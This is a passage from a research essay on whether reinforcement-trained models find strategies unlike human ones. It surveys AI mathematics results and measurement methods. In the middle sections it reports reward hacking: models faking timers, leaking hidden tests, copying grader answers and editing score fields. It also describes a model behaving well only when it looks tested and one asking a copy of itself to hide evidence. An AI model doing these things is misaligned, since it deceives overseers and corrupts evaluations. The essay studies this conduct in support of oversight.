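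Ten more results followed in August, from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each one solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten cost roughly $2,000. If that includes failed attempts, the trained model must have been fairly likely to find the solutions, because $2,000 wouldn't buy enough samples to find one-in-a-million outputs.

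On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. The average result took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

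The most discussed result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians proved in 1896 that none has a real part of 1, but nobody had since ruled out zeros arbitrarily close to 1. The manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*.

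Most mathematicians believe the Riemann hypothesis, so they already expected the 7/8 statement to be true and were surprised that anyone could prove it. The unit-distance result was less expected because it contradicted Erdős's conjecture.

### Known tools or unfamiliar ones

A proof can be new because it contains a new idea or because it combines old ideas that nobody had put together. The unit-distance disproof seems to be the second kind. In an unsigned article, TensorFeed says that the disproof solved a geometry problem using class field towers, chains of ever larger number systems that number theorists have studied for decades. TensorFeed argues that a model trained only on geometry would have had no reason to try them, while one trained on both fields could make the connection. If this is right, the model combined tools from human text in a way that people had missed. The evidence for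 this is weak because TensorFeed didn't test where the idea came from.

Mathematicians have said more about the importance of the results than about the methods. Kontorovich's remark is about how hard the problem was. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had earlier said that AI systems rose within a year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared the change to spending a lifetime learning to survive in a rainforest and then finding a huge resort with heated pools next door. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports both comments. We can't tell from either one whether the proofs contain unfamiliar ideas.

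In June, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, predicted large collaborations in which humans do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work, as Willison (2026) summarises it. That would leave new methods mostly to people. The October release is hard to reconcile with this prediction, since the model was given problems and produced whole proofs. It doesn't refute Tao, though, because a proof can be long and difficult without being creative. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports a complaint that the solutions haven't led to new fields of mathematical understanding. We would expect this if the model mainly recombined known tools, but a new field would take longer than a few days to appear.

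Some of the manuscripts are too hard to read for anyone to say whether their strategies fall outside human practice. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is a problem for premise 2, because an expert who can't follow a finished proof was unlikely to have foreseen it.

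It is also hard to tell whether optimisation or human data produced the result, because OpenAI hasn't named the model or published its prompts, and outsiders can't run pass@k tests on its base model.

### Whether people had done it already

The record of human mathematics is so large and scattered that even experts misjudge what is in it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers have also found that other people had already proved some of the results in the October 2026 release.

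Unpublished work makes it even harder to tell whether a strategy is new. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 more to formalise and verify. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster and Alpöge are right, part of the strategy came from people but would have looked new in a search of the published literature.

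Checking whether a proof is correct is easier, at least in principle. OpenAI provided versions of about 300 results in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and decide whether it is interesting. Readers have to follow the arguments for the other results themselves. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint. When International Business Times reported on the zeta-function result and a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, mathematicians hadn't confirmed either one.

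The mathematical results are strong evidence that trained models can find solutions that people had looked for and missed, but much weaker evidence that models use methods unfamiliar to people. However, a dangerous strategy could also be a new combination of familiar tools.

### Tampering with the clock

A real case closely resembles the example of the engineer whose model tampers with the clock. In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's o3 on a task that asks an agent to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny running time. OpenAI (2025) reported this in o3's system card, the safety report it published with the model. Across all tasks, METR found attempts at reward hacking in roughly 1% of runs. The Decoder reports that in another case, o3 looked up the reference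 answers that the test had already computed.

Tampering can average 1% across tasks and still be common on particular ones. If a model tampered at o3's rate, someone who ran the chip task ten times and kept the program with the best measured time would have about a 90% chance of getting a fake improvement.

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make one of METR's main measurements unusable. That measurement, a model's 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts in which it cheated.

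| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model.

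GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

The model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern has some basis, because in some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

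### What reward training adds

Several comparisons link cheating to reinforcement learning (RL). In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but was then trained only with RL. Thaman cautions that all the training after the base model differs between the two, so RL may not explain the entire gap.

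Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training with RL. The trained model exploited its instructions more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The rate rose by an average of 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks. Much of the RL was on coding and maths problems, so the models may have learned to cheat while training on them. But some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

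A team led by Pin-Yu Chen at IBM saw this happen during training. They built four environments with deliberate flaws. In one, the model graded its own answers and was rarely audited, and it learned to call them correct whether or not they were. In another, it submitted code in a file that also contained a field for the score, and it learned to change the score.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains that models found some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more and more. In other environments, cheating earned rewards from the start. A model that had learned one exploit often did better at others or found them sooner. A second model trained on the first one's outputs also cheated more.

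### New strategies or old cheating

Most of these exploits are ordinary cheating in new settings. Athletes and merchants falsified measurements long before computers, and a programmer who wanted to fake a speed test would quickly think of replacing the timer. IBM Research found that one model behaved safely only when a prompt looked like a test, and compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company programmed to run more cleanly during inspections. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models used two tricks that any sales manager would recognise. They asked friendly customers for ratings more often than angry ones, and they recorded invalid sales to reach a quota.

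Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, come closest to measuring how much of this behaviour is new. They took 32 real sets of rules that regulators had amended, or proposed to amend, after people found loopholes, and removed the amendments. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the remaining rules and the scoring system, then wrote plans without being told to look for loopholes. A second model simulated each plan's results, and reinforcement learning rewarded the highest-scoring plans. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, a new rule closed it before the next round.

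The model rediscovered 61% of the amended loopholes on average after RL, and 54% without it when the researchers drew the same number of plans. It could therefore already find most of these loopholes before RL, possibly because it had read about them. For airline tickets, the trained model recommended hidden-city ticketing, which travellers have known about for years. They book a connecting flight and get off at the connection because this costs less than a direct ticket.

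After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues found that 12.8% of the trained model's strategies matched no recorded amendment. This figure overstates how many were new, because it includes old loopholes that nobody has closed and plans that would fail in practice. For drug patents, the model proposed limits beyond the amendments already in force, including limits on product hopping, in which a company switches patients to a slightly changed drug to delay competition from cheaper copies. Legislators had already put such limits into bills, so these ideas weren't new either.

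Keeping the model close to its starting point did little to prevent this. Without any defence, the model found 70% of the loopholes in three of the environments. Lowering the temperature reduced this to 57% at best, and a KL penalty made almost no difference, as expected for strategies that the starting model already finds fairly often.

Optimisation produced Move 37 in Go but mostly familiar exploits in these tests. One likely reason is that AlphaGo could score well only by winning under the rules. A coding agent can often reach the files that score its work or the clock that times it, and tampering with them may be much easier than finding a better program. In one of Thaman's examples, the honest solution took about eight steps, while o3 found the answers in the grader's folder and copied them in two. A model that can get a full reward from a familiar cheat has no need to look for a new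 strategy. If developers block the easy cheats, further training may produce better honest work, but it may also produce less familiar exploits.

Thaman's results give some reason for optimism about closing loopholes. Simple changes, such as removing the agent's access to the grader's folder, cut the rate of exploits by 88% without making the agents less successful. But rules written in ordinary language are harder to repair. When Liu and colleagues continued training for 100 rounds in five environments, the model kept finding further loopholes until the end. Many of its later plans used the same trick as earlier ones but sounded more compliant with the new rules.

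Known exploits also look familiar partly because of how people find them. Thaman's software searches each run's records for six kinds of cheating he defined beforehand, and he warns that it may miss new kinds. Other evaluators also have to recognise a run as cheating before they can count it, so a strategy nobody had thought of could pass as honest success. Most of the cheating people have caught is familiar, but this is much weaker evidence about the cheating they haven't caught.

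## Measuring how far a model's strategies depart from human practice

Measuring how often a model departs from human practice requires a whole sample of its outputs, because individual exploits and discoveries are just the cases that somebody happened to notice. Researchers have several such measures, but each is also affected by things other than strategy, such as wording, skill or which people the model is compared with.

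### Probability under the base model

After reinforcement learning, a researcher can compute how probable the trained model's outputs are under its base model. Yue and colleagues did this for two maths problems and concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. The difficulty is that the surprisal of a text has two parts:

surprisal of text = surprisal of strategy + surprisal of wording, given the strategy

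In the engineer's example, suppose that caching has a surprisal of 0.5 nats under the base model and the false finish signal has 11.5. A 400-token answer that recommends caching, with wording that adds 1 nat per token, totals 400.5 nats. Suppose RL then makes the model's wording slightly more predictable, at 0.95 nats per token. An answer that uses the false signal now totals 391.5 nats, so by this measure the cheat would be more typical of the base model than the earlier honest answer. A change of style can also make an ordinary strategy look strange. At 1.1 nats per token, the answer that recommends caching would total 440.5 nats.

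The researcher can remove the effect of wording by drawing many answers from the base model, sorting them by strategy and counting the answers that use each strategy. This requires a very large number of answers when a strategy is rare, and it still measures distance from a model instead of from people.

### Overlap with existing text

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, compared outputs directly with human text by measuring how much of a text someone could assemble from pieces of existing web pages. For a chosen length L, they calculated the share of the text's words that are not part of any run of L or more words that also appears in a corpus of 900 million web documents. Their Creativity Index adds up this share over increasing values of L.

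If the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear together on some web page, and the other four belong to no matching run of five or more words, the share of unmatched words is 0.4 at L = 5 and L = 6. At L = 7 the share is 1, because no run of seven words matches. Summed over these three lengths, the index is 1.8.

Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. Training on human feedback lowered the models' scores by 30.1% on average, but by only 8.9% when close paraphrases also counted as matches, so much of the change was in wording. These results support premise 1, but they describe older models trained on human preferences, so they are weak evidence about outcome-based RL. The human texts also came from accomplished writers, who are more original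 than most people.

The main problem is that word overlap doesn't measure overlap in strategy. A fresh description of caching scores as novel, while a new kind of fraud described in standard business phrases doesn't. Word overlap would also miss the novelty of AlphaGo's Move 37, which is written as a coordinate that appears in many game records.

A model also looks more original if the corpus lacks the text the model was trained on. Lu and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4 against a corpus of outputs from newer open models, and human writers scored 30.3% higher than it did. But that comparison measures how much GPT-4 resembles other models, and two models could share a habit that no person has.

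### Predicting what people choose

Chess lets researchers compare a model's choices with people's without having to compare wording. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a program, Maia, to predict human moves. Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, but learned from games between people. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million online games by players in a narrow range of ratings. They tested Maia, Leela and the chess program Stockfish on roughly 500,000 positions per range, leaving out the opening moves and moves made in a hurry.

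The table gives each program's best result in any rating range from 1100 to 1900.

| Program | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, looking 1 move deep | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, looking 5 moves deep | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves deep | 41.1% |

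Adding a small look-ahead search lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is useful evidence on premise 5 because the network was still trained on human games and only the method of choosing a move changed.

Skill also affects how often a system's moves match human ones, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The strongest Leela matched people more often than the weaker versions did, probably because strong players of any kind find the obvious good moves. A system can therefore agree with people in most easy positions but depart from them in the few that decide the game.

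People also disagree with one another. If 60% of players choose one move and 40% another, a program that always plays the popular move matches a random player 60% of the time. A perfect imitator, which plays both moves at the human rates, matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so the more faithful imitation scores lower. A better measure would compare the surprisal of the system's moves with that of real players' moves, both under a good predictor of human moves. But the predictor has to suit the players' skill level. The Maia versions for players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in only 65% of positions, so a good club player could look unusual compared with beginners.

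### Experts and game records

Schut and colleagues needed a way to decide which of AlphaZero's chess concepts were new before teaching them to grandmasters. They first looked for positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and extracted concepts from the network's activity as it planned from those positions. They discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples. Finally, they compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity on AlphaZero's games.

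The grandmasters' comments gave some support to this filter. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they called some ideas "something new" or "not natural", though knowing where the ideas came from may have influenced them. The filter compares two sets of games as AlphaZero's network represents them. It doesn't compare AlphaZero's ideas with everything grandmasters know. Three of the four grandmasters had already chosen AlphaZero's move in some puzzles before any teaching. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, so not choosing a move doesn't show that the player hadn't thought of it.

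Hiding the source from the judges removes one of these problems. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), human judges rated ideas from teams of people and teams of language models without knowing which was which. The best 5% of the models' ideas scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.37 for the best 5% of human ideas. Because the score combined novelty with usefulness, a familiar but very practical idea could still do well. Judges can also mistake an idea for a new one when it comes from a field they don't know.

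Game records let researchers compare a move with more past play than a judge could remember. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. In each game, they found the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the records. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, players departed from earlier games noticeably sooner. Their new moves also improved. Before 2016, such a move lowered the estimated chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did, and afterwards the gap was about 0.1.

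The players weren't simply repeating openings from AI programs. The trend hardly changed when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from simulated AI games to the records and treated those games as if they had been played first.

An exact sequence of moves is a very narrow description, though. By move 21, 99% of games already differed from every earlier game, and most of them surely contained no new idea. The study also shows that human practice can change in response to AI. A Go program would look stranger compared with human games from 2015 than with those from 2021, so a claim that a strategy is outside human practice needs to specify the date of that practice.

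### Odd words in written reasoning

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that RL-trained models used odd vocabulary in their written reasoning. This is some evidence that RL does more than select among human personas, since the reasoning should stay readable if that were all it did. DeepSeek's models mixed languages in their reasoning, which may point to the same conclusion.

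But a model's wording can change while its plan stays the same, because a reward for a correct result puts little direct pressure on the words that lead to it. If a model came to write "fold" wherever an engineer would write "store the result", its reasoning would look strange, but its program would still use caching. A model can also describe an unprecedented plan in ordinary English. Researchers can tell these cases apart by hiding the reasoning and comparing only the programs or commands that the model produces.

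Strange vocabulary is still a problem for premise 2. An overseer who can't read the model's reasoning loses a chance to foresee its next action, even if that action is one people often take.

### People and agents on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 workers with four language-model agent systems on the same 16 tasks, in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even when they had the tools and training to use a graphical interface. The workers relied much more on visual tools.

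Whether this departs from human practice depends on which humans the agents are compared with. Few designers would draw a company logo by writing code, but programmers have drawn pictures that way for decades. The agents seem to have applied programmers' habits to design work. An overseer with a design background might well find this surprising.

*OR-License* (2026) compared agents with an expert on 31 tasks in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. The agents relied heavily on general-purpose solvers and, more often than the expert, changed how a problem was represented before solving it. The expert also exploited the structure of the problems, but at other points in the solution. Because the comparison used only one expert, it is hard to tell whether these differences reflect the agents' habits or that expert's.

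A study of repeated rock-paper-scissors matched the conditions more closely. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, used records of 411 people playing 300-round games against 15 simple programs. They had four models play the same opponents under the same scoring, with instructions based on those given to people. The strongest models won more often than people did.

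To compare the strategies behind these results, the researchers used AlphaEvolve to write short programs that predicted each player's next move. The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same two main parts, one that learned the value of each move and one that tried to predict the opponent. The program for Gemini kept a more detailed model of the opponent and also factored in what would have happened if Gemini had played differently. This looks like a more thorough version of human play. But the researchers acknowledge that a program can predict a player's choices accurately without working the way the player does.

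The largest comparison of strategies is in computer programming. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, collected human solutions to 1,000 contest problems, typically about 25 per problem, and had 24 models write 50 solutions to each. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different solutions in a set. It starts from a table of similarities between solutions and computes

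exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

where the λ are the table's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1. If 50 solutions form two equal groups, identical within each group and completely different between them, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the rest are zero. The score is then 2. If the groups contain 45 and 5 solutions, it is only 1.38.

The human solutions scored 14.27 for variety, compared with 4.84 for the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though it had written about twice as many solutions. Prompts designed to produce different approaches raised variety to as much as 70.5% of the human level when the number of solutions was equal. The models tended to use the approach most popular among people, and pooling solutions from all 24 models produced less variety than prompting one model well.

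This is good evidence for the typicality argument in ordinary programming. But the Vendi score measures how varied a model's solutions are, not how far they are from human practice. A model that always used one algorithm nobody had thought of would score 1, the same as a model that always used the most popular human algorithm. Jangra and Muresan also checked whether models could reproduce two chosen human approaches to each problem. This measures how much of human practice the models cover, but not how often they depart from it.

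### Counting strategies outside a human sample

A more direct test would count how often a model uses strategies that are missing from a sample of human solutions. Since no sample contains everything people do, researchers first have to estimate how much of human practice the sample leaves out.

Suppose they collect 200 human solutions to the engineer's task, sort them into strategies, and find that 12 strategies occur exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next person will use a strategy not yet in the sample by dividing the number of strategies seen once by the number of solutions. Here that is 12/200, or 6%. Alan Turing developed the method and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

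One justification comes from removing each of the 200 solutions in turn and checking whether its strategy appears among the other 199. The strategy is missing only if it occurred once, which is true for 12 of the solutions. A solution added to a sample of 199 should therefore use a new strategy about 6% of the time.

Now suppose that the model attempts the task 200 times and 60 attempts, or 30%, use strategies missing from the human sample. If it chose strategies as people do, about 12 would be missing. The excess seems too large to blame on a thin sample, but the 6% is itself uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N solutions is wrong by at most

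1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

With 200 solutions and γ = 0.05, the possible error is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee can't rule out a true human rate of 30%. The guarantee is very conservative because it has to hold for any mix of common and rare strategies. If the estimate stayed at 6%, researchers would need about 460 human solutions to bring the possible error below the 24-point gap.

Collecting a second sample of 200 human solutions would be more efficient. The researchers could count how many use strategies missing from the first 200. If 12 do, compared with 60 for the model, the difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 31. The small size of the first sample could not then explain the model's result by itself.

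The result would show that the model uses these strategies more often than people do, but not that people never use them. A strategy that people choose 0.3% of the time has a 55% chance of not appearing in 200 human solutions, and the model might choose it in 30% of its attempts. Researchers would still have to search public code and ask specialists about each unmatched strategy.

The test can also miss a rare but serious departure. Suppose a model copies human behaviour perfectly except for using an unprecedented exploit in 5% of attempts. About 21 of its 200 attempts would then fall outside the first human sample, compared with 12 of the second group of human solutions, and chance could easily produce that difference. It is more informative to check whether many of the unmatched attempts use the same strategy. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) mentions the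 Chao estimator, which uses the numbers of types seen once and twice to estimate how many types remain unseen. If six human strategies occurred twice, its usual form gives 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 unseen strategies. Together they account for about 6% of human solutions, or half a percent each on average, so ten model attempts with the same unseen strategy would stand out.

### What the test needs

Researchers have to agree on how broadly to describe a strategy before they count anything. Very narrow descriptions make every solution unique, so both the human estimate and the model's share rise towards 100%, while very broad descriptions reduce both to zero. Either extreme hides a real difference between the model and humans. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes a mild form of this problem, in which treating paraphrases as separate types inflates the Good–Turing estimate.

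*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) offers a practical rule for mathematics. Two solutions usually belong together if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both. Applying such a rule still takes judgment. When Jangra and Muresan had six language models compare pairs of programs, the models' judgments differed mainly in where they drew the line between similar and different. Even among the 7,623 pairs finally selected as algorithmically different, 675 got identical labels for their general approach, techniques and data structures. The people or models that sort the solutions should therefore fix the categories in advance and not know which solutions came from the model being tested.

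The people in the sample also need to be comparable with the model. If the agent can edit the timer and the engineers can't, the agent may cheat more only because it has more opportunity. Both groups need the same instructions, tools and reward for a fast result, and enough time for a serious attempt. The human sample should include specialists as well as typical users, because a model trained on specialists' text will have learned their tricks. If some participants use AI assistants, their solutions may contain the strategies the researchers are trying to detect.

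Finally, before seeing any results, the overseers should write down which strategies they expect, specifically enough to check. Otherwise almost any strategy can seem obvious afterwards. A limit on the number of forecasts would stop them from listing every possibility. The 200 model attempts might then divide as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Overseers forecast it | Overseers did not forecast it |
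|---|---|---|
| In the human sample | 120 | 20 |
| Not in the human sample | 45 | 15 |

In 60 attempts, the model used a strategy that no one in the human sample had used, but the overseers had forecast 45 of these and could have prepared for them. They were unprepared for 35 attempts in total, and in 20 of those the model used a strategy that someone in the human sample had used.
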